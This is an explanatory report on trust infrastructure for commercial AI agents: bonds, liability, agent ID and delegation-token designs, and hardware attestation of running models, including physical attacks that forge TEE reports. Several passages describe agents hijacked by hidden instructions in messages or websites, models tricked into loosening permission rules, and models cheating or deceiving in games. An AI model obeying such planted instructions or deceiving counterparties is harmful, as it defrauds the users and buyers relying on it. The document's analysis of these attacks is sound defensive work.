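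A business registry's signature is weak evidence that a company can pay for harm it causes. Shavell noted that American states typically required no minimum capital to set up a company. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds that inability to pay is a particularly acute problem for AI legal services, which often come from young companies with little money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of the problem's practical effects from studies of liability for environmental damage.

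An obvious answer is to collect the money in advance. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before anyone certifies them. Since the bond would already be posted, an issuer could list it in the credential next to the operator's name.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) gives a formula for how large such a stake should be. Suppose a well-reviewed agent handles $10,000 of customers' money each month and earns a 5% fee. It could steal half the money, and starting again under a new name would cost it $1,000. Cheating would therefore make it $4,000 this month, compared with $500 for honest work. In the simplest version of the formula, which ignores the cost of tying up money, a stake of $3,500 makes the two equal. A smaller stake may be enough if cheating would also lose the agent future customers.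 But a better reputation brings in more money to steal, so the most trusted agent can have the most to gain from cheating.

Bonds also have drawbacks. Friedman and Resnick point out that some authority must decide when the holder has forfeited a bond. Shavell objects that a high asset requirement excludes firms that could easily cover the losses they are likely to cause, but not the largest losses they could cause. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a reserve that pays out automatically when an agent breaks a promise that software can check. The provider could deliberately trigger violations in its own sessions and drain the reserve before real customers file their claims.

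### Accidents and hijacked agents

The deterrence condition applies to an operator that decides whether to cheat. But an honest dealer's agent may misread the stock database and describe a cracked boiler as sound, or follow instructions an attacker hid in a message and give out the attacker's bank details. In neither case did anyone at the dealership weigh a gain against a sanction. In the hijacking, the credential leads to the dealer and makes the attacker no easier to trace.

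Liability can still reduce such losses, but only through the care an operator takes beforehand, such as testing the agent or restricting its tools. Shavell's model is about this kind of care. Suppose that $200 of testing would cut the chance of a $5,000 loss from 10% to 4%. The testing prevents an expected loss of $300, so it is worth doing. Under strict liability, a dealer must pay for every loss, and one that has the money will do the testing. A dealer with only $800 would save 6% of $800, or $48, so it won't. Testing saves money only for dealers with more than about $3,300.

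Under a negligence rule, a dealer that has taken proper care owes nothing. Testing then removes the whole 10% risk of having to pay, so it makes sense for any dealer with more than $2,000. Shavell proved more generally that a negligence rule induces proper care at lower wealth than strict liability does. But the rule requires a court to decide what proper care is, which may be hard for a technology that changes every few months.

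Tracing matters here as well. If victims could identify the dealer only half the time, even a rich dealer under strict liability would save only $150 by testing, so the dealer would not test.

Compulsory insurance can help make a poor operator as careful as a rich one if the insurer can observe how careful the operator is and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, a fully insured operator takes no care at all in Shavell's model. Few judgment-proof operators would buy full cover voluntarily, because someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 claim spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Signed evidence about an agent's model and tools might be more useful to an insurer than to a buyer, because an insurer can afford to test that configuration and set a premium for it.

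The operator may also be the wrong party to hold liable. *Delegation Rights* proposes placing responsibility on whoever can best prevent or control the risk. If a model readily obeys hidden instructions, that party may be its developer, and a credential that names only the operator doesn't tell the victim who the developer is.

### When holding a credential is a signal

Besides changing what an operator does, a credential can indicate whether the operator is honest, if honest operators are more willing to obtain it than dishonest ones. Economists call this a signal. It separates the two groups when the extra business it brings is worth more than the credential costs an honest operator but less than it costs a dishonest one.

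Suppose a credential brings a dealer $1,000 of extra profit. If it costs $300, honest and dishonest dealers will both get it, so buyers learn nothing from it. Now suppose it requires a $2,000 bond, which the dealer forfeits for proven fraud. An honest dealer might face a 2% chance of losing the bond by mistake, an expected cost of $40. A dealer that plans to cheat might face a 70% chance, or $1,400, and will stay away.

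An identifier can deter cheats even if it is free. A cheat who takes Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier, for example, cannot start again under a new one. In their model, declining the identifier signals that a player is untrustworthy, and in equilibrium everybody takes one. Entry fees work less well, because a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat also keeps out honest people for whom the money matters more. A website certificate has a similar weakness if a real shop and a fake one pay the same for it.

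A model credential looks like a poor signal by this test, since a developer charges an honest dealer and a fraudster the same price. It would be a better signal if the model often refused to deceive customers, because a fraudster who used it would then lose income from fraud and an honest dealer would not.

### Agents that read each other's code

Fines and lost business come after the harm. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, described a way for strangers to cooperate without either. Each player hands a computer a program that will choose its move, and each program can read the other. One player submits this:

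*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, cheat.*

If the other player submits the same text, both programs cooperate, and with Friedman and Resnick's payoffs each player earns 1. A player who submits anything else faces a program that cheats and earns at most 0. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, even though they play only once and neither knows who the other is. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any outcome of a game in which each player does at least as well as it could if all the others tried to hurt it.

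The example is fragile, because an extra space in one program would make both cheat. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used programs that each look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. These programs need not be copies, because they reason about each other's behaviour instead of comparing text (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

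Real programs have been harder to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which this kind of analysis proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language models playing such games both cooperated and deceived. Commercial agents usually know much less about each other than the players in these games do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that two agents may know little more than that they share a model family or a company.

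### Attested code and attested weights

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or brings a loss. Published code can be a commitment if the other side can confirm that it is the code being run. Hardware attestation is meant to provide that confirmation.

Suppose the dealer offers to put the $500 deposit under the control of a short program. The program pays the dealer when the courier confirms delivery, and refunds the buyer after 14 days if no confirmation arrives. The buyer's agent can read those rules, compute the program's hash and compare it with the hash in a report signed by the chip. The agent then knows what will happen to the deposit in either case, whatever the dealer's character, as long as the chip and the courier are reliable. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that such commitments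 become difficult when the other side can't inspect all the code, or when someone can change it after inspection.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's messages for harmful or false content. The chip attests to the public guardrail while the agent stays private. The verification caught every simulated attempt to alter the guardrail, the chip's report or the agent's reply. But one of the guardrails used recognised only 54% of unsafe content, and an operator can study a public guardrail to find messages that get past it. The dealer has committed itself to running the check, but its agent may still mislead the buyer.

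A buyer learns less from a hash of the model weights. The hash can confirm which file the dealer has loaded, but the file contains billions of numbers and no readable rule for answering a customer's question about the boiler. If the developer has published the weights, the buyer's agent could run its own copy and ask it the same question. But that copy would lack the dealer's system prompt, tools and earlier messages, and it might answer differently if asked again.

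Matching hashes don't recreate Tennenholtz's result either. His two programs cooperate because their shared text instructs them to cooperate with a copy. Two agents with identical weights have no such instruction unless someone gives them one, and a model that cheats strangers may just as readily cheat a copy of itself. The dealer could also give its copy a system prompt that tells it to take advantage of any agent with the same hash.

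## Published designs for agent IDs

A dealer can give any model a dishonest system prompt, so an ID that covers only the model leaves out much of what a buyer needs to know. Published designs for agent IDs are meant to cover more than the model, such as a single chat session, a user's permission, or the whole program around the model.

Published designs for agent IDs are evidence of what a credential can contain and what a relying party can check, but not evidence that anyone uses such credentials or that using them reduces fraud. In April 2026 Otsuka and colleagues reviewed ten standards, laws and guidelines that bear on agent identity and rated only one, SPIFFE and its related standards, ready for production. These standards identify a running process but not its model or prompt. A more ambitious draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, still had "TODO Security" in place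 of a security analysis. Otsuka and colleagues also cite a figure that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right.

### An ID for each session

In the 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues, an ID consists of an identifier for one session and a set of attributes. The attributes can cover past behaviour (such as incident reports), properties (such as test results), context (such as the system prompt) and relationships to other agents. Each attribute can apply to one session, to all of a user's sessions, or to every session that runs a given version of a system. The ID of the dealer's sales agent could therefore link to complaints about that agent, about the dealer, or about the system the agent runs on.

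An agent's ID can name its host and link to the ID of the agent that started it. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent sets up sub-agents at several hosting companies and has them all make scam calls. The police could follow the links from the sub-agents' IDs back to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could also trace internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. A user can also break the chain of links by manually copying the text of an old session into a new one.

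Chan and colleagues set four conditions for trusting an ID, and the first three each address an attack. Encrypted connections prevent tampering with an ID on its way to the relying party. Signatures prevent ID spoofing, in which an attacker attributes its own ID to a trusted author. In instance spoofing, an attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. To prevent this, Chan and colleagues propose tying the ID cryptographically to the agent's messages, with methods that publishers already use to label the origin of images.

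A dealer that writes and signs its own ID passes all three checks. Chan and colleagues left the fourth condition, trust in the author, out of their design. They also say it is unclear what information in an ID would justify refusing to deal with an agent. People can also lend their IDs, or buy goods for someone who has none, as adults buy alcohol for minors. If attackers can forge IDs that everyone relies on, investigators may accuse innocent users who lack the expertise to show what went wrong, so an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

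*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among different parties. Identity binding establishes the identity of a person or company and links them to an agent. Certification covers claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use and how much it may do without approval. The agent ID holds the results of both. A bank could confirm who the dealer is and a testing laboratory could report on the agent, so neither would have to sign for something it doesn't know.

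Binding does not require the dealer's name to be public. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only when a buyer has grounds for a claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. This would still deter fraud, because the buyer needs the name only after a fraud has happened.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* recommends that certificates contain only claims an issuer can feasibly know. An issuer may not be able to know whether an agent will ever break a safety rule. Sometimes the buyer can check the work instead of the agent. A customer who can't judge a programming agent can still run tests on its code, but a café owner can't test a boiler through a chat window.

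### Delegation tokens

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, start from the user's authority. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one site with an account from another, or let an app read their calendar. For the café owner it would work like this:

1. The owner logs in to an OpenID provider, such as Google, which signs a token about the owner.
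2. The owner registers the shopping agent with the provider. A second token describes the agent and can include its documentation, abilities and limits.
3. The owner signs a third token, the delegation token, which allows the agent to spend up to $2,000 on an espresso machine before Friday. It contains references to the first two tokens, such as their hashes, so nobody can attach the permission to a different agent.
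4. The dealer's agent verifies the tokens through the provider before it accepts the order.

Payment companies call a similar signed record a mandate. It mainly protects the dealer, who learns that the order is genuine. The café owner learns something about the dealer only if the sales agent presents its own tokens.

The description of the agent can be useful too. South and colleagues imagine a diagnostic agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's account. The portal gives the agent a patient's whole file, including a video it can't process, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If a token had recorded that the agent reads only text, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

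Permissions are hard to write down. "Find me a decent machine" is clear enough to a person, but software can't enforce it. South and colleagues recommend strict rules about resources, such as which accounts an agent may use. A language model can translate the user's wishes into such rules for the user to review. The user may miss a mistake, and an attacker may be able to trick the model into writing a looser rule.

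According to Otsuka and colleagues, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, proposes a token with separate fields for the user and the agent, so that an agent no longer has to pose as its user. The foundation also relies on a method that sends approval requests to the user's phone. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people can keep up with agents, and South and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests approve them without reading them.

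OIDC-A, the proposal by Nagabhushanaradhya, adds a format for longer chains of delegation. Suppose the shopping agent asks a second agent to arrange delivery. The chain would then have two steps:

| Step | Who delegates | Who receives | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Café owner | Shopping agent | Buy a machine, book delivery |
| 2 | Shopping agent | Delivery agent | Book delivery |

The courier's software checks that the steps are in the right order and that it trusts the issuer of each. It also checks that whoever received authority in step 1 is the one delegating in step 2, and that step 2 adds no new permission. This chain passes, but it would fail if step 2 also allowed the delivery agent to issue refunds.

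However, OIDC-A makes the delegation chain optional and requires only the most recent delegator, so a compliant token could identify the shopping agent and omit the café owner. Signatures on the individual steps are also optional, and without them the courier relies on the login server to report correctly who authorised whom. OIDC-A recommends evidence for the model's name, such as a report signed by a processor, but doesn't require it.

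### Identifiers without a central provider

An OpenID provider handles every login, so it can track an agent across many services. Decentralised identifiers avoid this. The agent's controller creates an identifier and a pair of keys, then publishes the public key in a shared registry, often a blockchain. Any number of issuers can sign credentials about that identifier, and the agent presents them directly to whoever asks.

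In *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) propose an unusually full agent ID record. It can include the agent's creator, deployer, owner, tools and known limitations, as well as a hash of the model's parameters. One of their sample credentials places an agent in the 95th percentile of a community's trust scores. This ranking is much closer than a model hash to the ratings that FIRE's certified reputation component accepts.

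Their framework also has the most thorough revocation method. An issuer can mark a credential as invalid in a public status list. To stop an agent altogether, a central authority marks its session as ended in a shared database. Software at each service checks the database and blocks further requests. This makes revocation fast but puts a central authority back into a decentralised design.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, go further into what an issuer should check before it signs:

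1. The controller creates one pair of keys for changing the agent's public record and another for the agent's daily use. A thief who steals the everyday key can't rewrite the record.
2. The issuer confirms who controls the agent, for example through a trusted registry or a website whose owner is known.
3. To check the model, the issuer sends a new prompt and looks for a watermark in the reply. This is a hidden pattern in the model's text that anyone can detect with public information.
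4. The issuer tries out each tool the agent claims to have, runs standard tests of its abilities, and records the scores in a credential.

When the buyer's agent later meets the sales agent, it checks the signatures, issuers and expiry dates, then runs two live tests. In the first, the sales agent must summarise a text, look up the date and compute a hash within a time limit. In the second, both agents hash their record of the conversation and compare the results. Passing shows that the sales agent works and hasn't lost track of the conversation, but a dishonest agent can pass both. The shared record can't include the dealer's private system prompt, because the buyer's agent has to compute the same hash.

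Xu and colleagues tried their system on a test blockchain. Registering an identifier took about 15 seconds and would have cost an estimated $0.88 on the main Ethereum network. The full check took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or 50 pairs ran it at once. The procedure is therefore affordable, though slow for a small purchase. The experiments did not measure whether the watermark test catches a dealer that lies about its model. A dealer could answer the issuer's prompt with the named model and serve customers with a cheaper one. The security proof assumes that issuers act correctly. The buyer's checks cover expiry but not revocation.

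### Tying an operator to a program

In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that a key doesn't establish who is operating an agent or what code it runs. Someone who stole the key could run a different program under its owner's name. Their design adds a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone confirm a statement about secret data without seeing the data. The agent's identifier combines hashes of its program and configuration with its user's ID.

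The first is the operator's face. The operator's device turns a camera image into a list of 128 numbers and compares it with a stored list:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If each list describing a face had two numbers instead of 128, a stored face of (3, 4) and a new image of (4, 3) would have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The operator would pass a threshold of 0.9. The proof shows that the similarity reached the threshold without revealing either list.

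The proof also shows that the agent's configuration has the same hash as the version on the blockchain. If that configuration includes the system prompt, the dealer can't change the prompt without leaving a trace, though the buyer still can't read it.

Finally, each turn of the conversation has a proof that the registered program processed the input. This proof includes a check of the previous turn's proof, so nobody can remove or reorder turns. When the program calls a model over the internet, the proof also covers the encrypted connection and shows which company's server sent the answer.

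This proof is stronger evidence about the program than a signature is, because a dealer that swaps in different code can't produce a valid proof for the old identifier. But a program hash is informative only if someone trustworthy has read the program. The proof also doesn't cover the model, so it traces an answer to a server but not to particular weights on that server. Nor can the face check establish that a live person was present, because the proof covers the comparison of the numbers but not the camera. In Lin and colleagues' example, the user is a laptop retailer's sales division, which would have to choose an employee to provide the face.

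Registering an agent takes 507,763 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work. At the prices Xu and colleagues assumed, this costs about $7.70, nearly nine times as much as registering an identifier in AgentDID.

### Who stands behind each field

The designs differ most in how much they leave to an issuer's word.

| Design | What it identifies | Who signs | Fields for model, developer and operator | Revocation | What rests on someone's word |
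|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session IDs (2024) | One session | The ID's author, such as the hosting company | System identifier and documentation; host's name; no separate developer field | No set procedure | Every attribute |
| Delegation tokens | A user, an agent and a permission | OpenID provider for the user's token; user for the permission | Model details optional; user's identity | Expiry date or an address for checking status | The agent's description |
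| OIDC-A | A running instance | Login server | Model; "provider", which may be developer or operator; latest delegator | Recommended, but with no set procedure | The model's name, unless the agent supplies attestation |
| Zero-trust framework | An agent | Several issuers | Model hash; creator; deployer and owner | Status lists and a central logout | That the hash matches the running model |
| AgentDID | An agent | Several issuers | Base model; origin; controller | Expiry date only | That the issuer tested the agent properly and the model hasn't changed since |
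| Binding Agent ID | A program, its configuration and its user | User for permissions; a proof covers the program | Program hash; user ID; no developer field | Deregistration on the blockchain | The user's original identity check, and which model the server ran |

In all six designs, a relying party that wants to know which model is answering depends on somebody's statement, unless the agent adds attestation. A model hash doesn't remove this dependence. Otsuka and colleagues describe the zero-trust framework as one in which any change to the model invalidates the agent's identity. But Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, object that the hash is only an entry in a record, and that an attacker who compromises the issuer can get a different model certified. The objection is sound, because somebody must compute the hash of the model that is actually running, and a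 remote buyer can't.

Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's behaviour with its documentation. If the documented response time is at most 200 milliseconds and the agent takes 220, their system flags the difference. They acknowledge that an overloaded server could cause the same delay. A copy of the model fine-tuned to deceive customers might also run at the documented speed. Their design includes an issuer's signature in the model's record but excludes trusted hardware, so it still has the problem they identify.

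They also point out that a hash shared by many agents can't identify any one of them. A role rule in FIRE, however, needs a feature that many agents share.

### Privacy and personhood credentials

A credential that contains more information also exposes more. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that if someone leaks a log of agent activity, attackers can use it to identify valuable targets, find the websites those agents visit often, and plant hidden instructions there. Advertisers could also track an ID across sites, much as they track browser cookies.

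Selective disclosure limits the damage by letting the holder of several signed claims show only those that a deal requires. The dealer could prove that it is a registered company without revealing its owner's address. With a zero-knowledge proof, it could also show that its model is on an approved list without revealing which model it is. An agent can also use a different identifier with each service, which South and colleagues suggest as protection against tracking by OpenID providers. But if a dealer shows every buyer a new identifier, buyers can't combine their ratings of it, which brings back the problem of free names.

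A personhood credential is meant to show that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. On its own, it doesn't identify an AI system or give any information about an agent's model or permissions. South and colleagues propose combining it with a delegation token. A forum for people could then admit agents that act for a verified person and keep out agents that act for no one. If each person can get only one personhood credential, the credential resembles Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifier, which can deter cheating but can't support a lawsuit.

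### Who a compulsory ID would shut out

People who run agents on their own computers have no hosting company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues warn that if services require one, these people must either move to a host or lose access. They suggest a service that issues IDs automatically, as Let's Encrypt does with website certificates. That would let these people keep their access, but an ID that anyone can get automatically does little to establish who deserves trust.

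Those who do have IDs face other risks. Services may learn that some feature of an ID goes along with fraud and turn away everyone whose ID has it, including honest users. For example, a rule that FIRE learned from past purchases could exclude every dealer that uses a cheap model. Losing anonymity can also endanger whistleblowers and people with reason to fear for their safety. Even a voluntary scheme can become hard to refuse if agents with IDs prefer to deal only with each other.

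Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited trials, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. A service could slow down agents that have no ID instead of refusing them. An ID should include the user's identity only when the stakes are high. Similarly, a shopping agent could buy a $20 gasket from an unidentified seller but ask for credentials before paying a $500 deposit.

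## Hardware attestation of a running model, and laboratory attacks on it

Hardware attestation could let the café owner's agent check the sales agent's model without trusting the hosting firm's claim about it. The chip reports what software is loaded and signs the report with a key that only a genuine chip should have, so a buyer's agent can check what is running on a remote machine.

The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that is supposed to keep out even the machine's owner. *πCreds* (2026) notes that the current designs, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a server with others. Ordinary software can run inside one without changes. Intel's older SGX protects a single program.

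### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose the dealer rents a protected virtual machine and runs a model whose developer has published the weights. The check would go like this:

1. The developer hashes the weights, signs the hash and publishes it as a reference value.
2. The server starts the virtual machine, and the processor hashes the software in its initial memory.
3. That software reads the weights from a disk, hashes them and enters the result in a register that it can add to but not rewrite. It does the same with the system prompt.
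4. The software creates a new pair of keys for its connections and keeps the private key inside the protected area.
5. The café owner's agent sends a fresh random number.
6. The processor signs a report that contains the hashes, the version of its own firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip), and a further hash of the random number together with the new public key.
7. A verifier follows the certificates from the report's signature back to the chip's manufacturer and checks for revoked ones. It rejects outdated firmware and compares the hashes with the reference values.
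8. If everything matches, the café owner's agent opens an encrypted connection to the holder of the private key from step 4 and asks about the boiler.

The register in step 3 works by hashing its old contents together with each new entry:

new value = H(old value, hash of the file)

If the dealer loads a different model in the afternoon, the register changes again, and the dealer can't get the morning's value back without restarting the machine. The server also keeps a plain list of the files. The verifier repeats the calculation from the list, and if it arrives at the value in the report, nobody has removed an entry. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that a policy determines which files the software measures. A verifier therefore has to check that the policy includes the weights.

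In step 7, the certificates for an Intel machine form a short chain. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a small Intel program signs the report with an attestation key. A second key, which belongs to that processor, has signed the attestation key, and Intel certifies the second key. The buyer's agent can run the verifier itself or use a service such as Intel Trust Authority, which is independent of the company that hosts the machine but not of Intel. According to *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), that service can check an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics processor together.

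### Where the chain can break

A fresh random number proves that the report is new, but not that it comes from the machine that answers the questions. The dealer could forward the number to a genuine machine running the named model, pass on its report, and then answer the café owner's agent with a cheaper model running elsewhere. Including the connection's public key in the report prevents this. The private key exists only inside the protected machine, so the replies must pass through the software that the processor measured. *C8s* (2026) applies the same idea to the connections between servers in a cluster.

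Large models do most of their arithmetic on a graphics processor, or GPU, so the protection must cover that chip too. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) lists the H100, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 as NVIDIA chips that support a confidential mode, and *C8s* adds that they need a main processor with similar protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that this mode encrypts the link between the two processors and the links between GPUs. The GPU releases its session keys only after it passes attestation.

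The GPU's report covers its firmware and settings. Evidence about the weights comes from software on the main processor. In the design of *PAL\*M* (2026), that software must also obtain and check the GPU's report. If someone can forge the main processor's report, the evidence about the weights is unreliable even when the GPU's report is genuine.

The hash from step 2 describes the machine as it started. The register extends the record to files that the software loads later, but an attacker who exploits a bug in a running program can change its behaviour without changing any file. The launch measurement also leaves out the hardware tables that a host supplies to a virtual machine as it boots. These tables can contain code, so a malicious host can use them to run its own code inside the protected machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites work by Takekoshi and colleagues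 on these tables.

### Signed models and reference hashes

The comparison in step 7 needs a trustworthy reference hash. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, the developer's published description of a model, does not cryptographically guarantee that a deployed model matches it.

Developers can publish such hashes through model signing. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, maintains a format in which the developer hashes every file of a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. The developer can sign with its own key or use Sigstore, a free service that issues a certificate valid for a few minutes to someone who logs in with an existing account. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where the developer can spot signatures that someone else made in its name. SLSA, a set of rules for securing software production, adds a signed record of the inputs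 and the system that produced a file. Attestation is still needed to show that a server has loaded the model, because none of these signatures shows that.

Hosting firms often compress a model's weights to save memory, which changes the hash even if they sell the compressed model under the same name. The developer would have to sign a hash for each version, or a protected machine could do the compression and sign a report containing the hashes of the original and compressed weights.

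With a closed model, the buyer has no file to hash and depends on the developer for the reference value. Imamura observes that the verifier can then confirm only that "something with this digest is running" (a digest is a hash). The developer might have published the hash of a smaller model than the one it advertises. *Hollow-LLM Attack* exploits a similar gap in proofs that need no special hardware. The provider pads a small model with trivial weights to match the size of a large one, and the proof remains valid. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes existing cryptographic proofs as too slow for large language models.

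### What a valid report covers

Even if every link holds, the report answers only some of the questions that matter to the café owner.

| What the buyer might want to know | What a valid report provides |
|---|---|
| Which weights the server loaded | A hash to compare with the developer's |
| Which program serves the model | A hash, useful if someone trustworthy has read the code |
| Which system prompt the agent has | A hash that exposes changes but not the text |
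| How the developer trained the model | Nothing |
| Whether the stock records and messages the agent reads are true | Nothing |
| What outside tools and services do | Nothing |
| Who has physical control of the machine | Nothing |

If someone tampered with the training data so that the model gives false answers about boilers, the model's hash will still match the expected value. If the dealer's stock database lists a cracked boiler as sound, even an untampered model on a fully attested machine will repeat the error.

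The system prompt is harder, because the dealer may have good reasons to keep it private. Imamura proposes a method for learning something about secret material without reading it. It uses two extra protected machines, both running public software that the verifier can inspect:

1. A builder turns the dealer's secret source code into a program. It signs a report with the hash of the source and the hash of the program.
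2. An auditor runs tests on the source code. It signs a report with the hash of the source, the test settings and the results.
3. The dealer's server runs the program and signs an ordinary attestation report.

The verifier checks that the server is running the program the builder produced, and that the builder and the auditor used the same source code. It then knows how that code did in the tests, without having seen the source or the program.

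The secret material can also be a model's weights or an application's configuration, in which case the method skips the builder. A dealer could submit its system prompt, and a language model inside the auditor could report whether the prompt instructs the agent to conceal defects. Developers could use the same method to tie evaluation results to attested weights.

Imamura's much more modest prototype runs Bandit, a program that looks for security flaws in Python code, inside Intel SGX. Imamura warns that a dealer can run many audits and present only the favourable ones. Buyers should therefore specify which tests they require. A result is only as reliable as the test, and a dealer could reword a dishonest prompt until it passed.

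### Agents that call a model elsewhere

Many agents call a model on a developer's server, and attesting the dealer's machine then covers only the short program that makes the call.

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, propose checking such an agent one component at a time. An Agent Identity Document describes the agent's configuration and names a kind of proof for each component. For calls to a model over the internet, they favour a notary-confirmed transcript of the encrypted connection. The transcript shows which server sent the reply while hiding secrets such as passwords. For public information, such as price feeds, a simple relay program in a trusted execution environment is often enough.

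Calls with transcripts usually took less than three times as long as ordinary ones. Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that produces proofs for each decision.

Their main adversary is the host, which may swap models, invent replies or suppress them. A valid proof shows that a reply came from the agent in the document. But Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services behave as specified, so their transcripts, like Lin and colleagues' proofs, don't identify the model on the server. A host can also choose which genuine replies to deliver. For example, a dishonest dealer could ask its agent about the boiler ten times and send the buyer only the most optimistic answer, with a valid proof.

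### Who offers attested inference

Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and protecting it slows it only slightly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a small open model on one H100 with and without protection. With a single request, protection reduced output from 117 to 99 tokens (word fragments) per second, or about 15%. With 64 requests at once, it reduced output from 971 to 943, or less than 3%. The wait for the first token grew by 9% with one request and 16% with 64. Commercial services handle many requests at a time, so they would lose little output.

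Cai and colleagues saw adoption as the main obstacle. Providers have to install the hardware and offer attestation to their customers, and someone has to publish hashes for the models and the software that serves them.

So far the large cloud companies have mainly sold this protection to businesses that bring their own software. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all marketing confidential computing for AI in 2024, and Google announced protected servers with H100 chips in May 2025. A dealer could rent such a server to run an open model, but not a closed model that it reaches through the developer's service, because the developer controls the machines that model runs on.

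Smaller companies offer similar services. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes Phala Cloud, which provides protected machines with GPUs and has Ritual as a customer. It also covers Darkbloom, a project that runs models on people's Apple computers. The essay describes Darkbloom's protection as weaker because it relies on operating system security instead of encrypted memory.

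Consumers encounter the technology mostly as a privacy measure. Wombatech (2025) reports that AMD's SEV-SNP is a key defence for the AI features in Meta's WhatsApp, whose users want assurance that Meta can't read their messages. The same chip can also help the café owner's agent check which model a stranger is running, but this requires a published hash for the model and a dealer that passes on the attestation report.

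### Attacks with access to the machine

In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. Intel and AMD server chips encrypt the memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) links this weakness to Intel's earlier decision to give up stronger encryption in order to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

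TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that Intel certifies for an individual processor, from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. With that key they could sign a report about any software on any computer, even if no protected area existed. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran without protection, by presenting an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. According to the Ritual employee's essay, one of their forged reports received Intel's highest rating even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

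Researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest chips. An attacker who stole an attested connection's private key this way could answer the café owner's agent from another computer, even though the attestation report was genuine.

Chuang and colleagues built their device for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, whereas an earlier study had put the cost of such a device at about $170,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) includes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, though the attack also requires control of the operating system. KU Leuven says the Battering RAM attack costs less than 50 euros and that someone with brief access, such as a maintenance worker, could carry it out without leaving a trace.

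This table compares these three attacks with three more that researchers disclosed in 2026 and that need no physical access.

| Attack | What it affected | What the attacker needs | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX; forged reports | Physical access, under $1,000, under 45 minutes | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP; protected memory | Physical access, under €50 | Intel and AMD issued advisories; both noted the need for physical access |
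| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; forged Intel reports | Physical access, under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP; running virtual machines | Control of the host's software | AMD: low severity, patched |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP; memory and forged reports | Control of the host's software | AMD issued updates |
| BadFuse, May 2026 | First AMD chips with SEV-SNP; forged reports | Control of the host's software and firmware | AMD: no further action |

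Manufacturers mainly respond to the physical attacks by saying that they never promised to stop them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason for announcing no fix for TEE.fail. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption in its existing processors, so the weakness will remain for as long as those processors are in use. AMD has sometimes fixed attacks that it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for one such attack, which also needs physical access.

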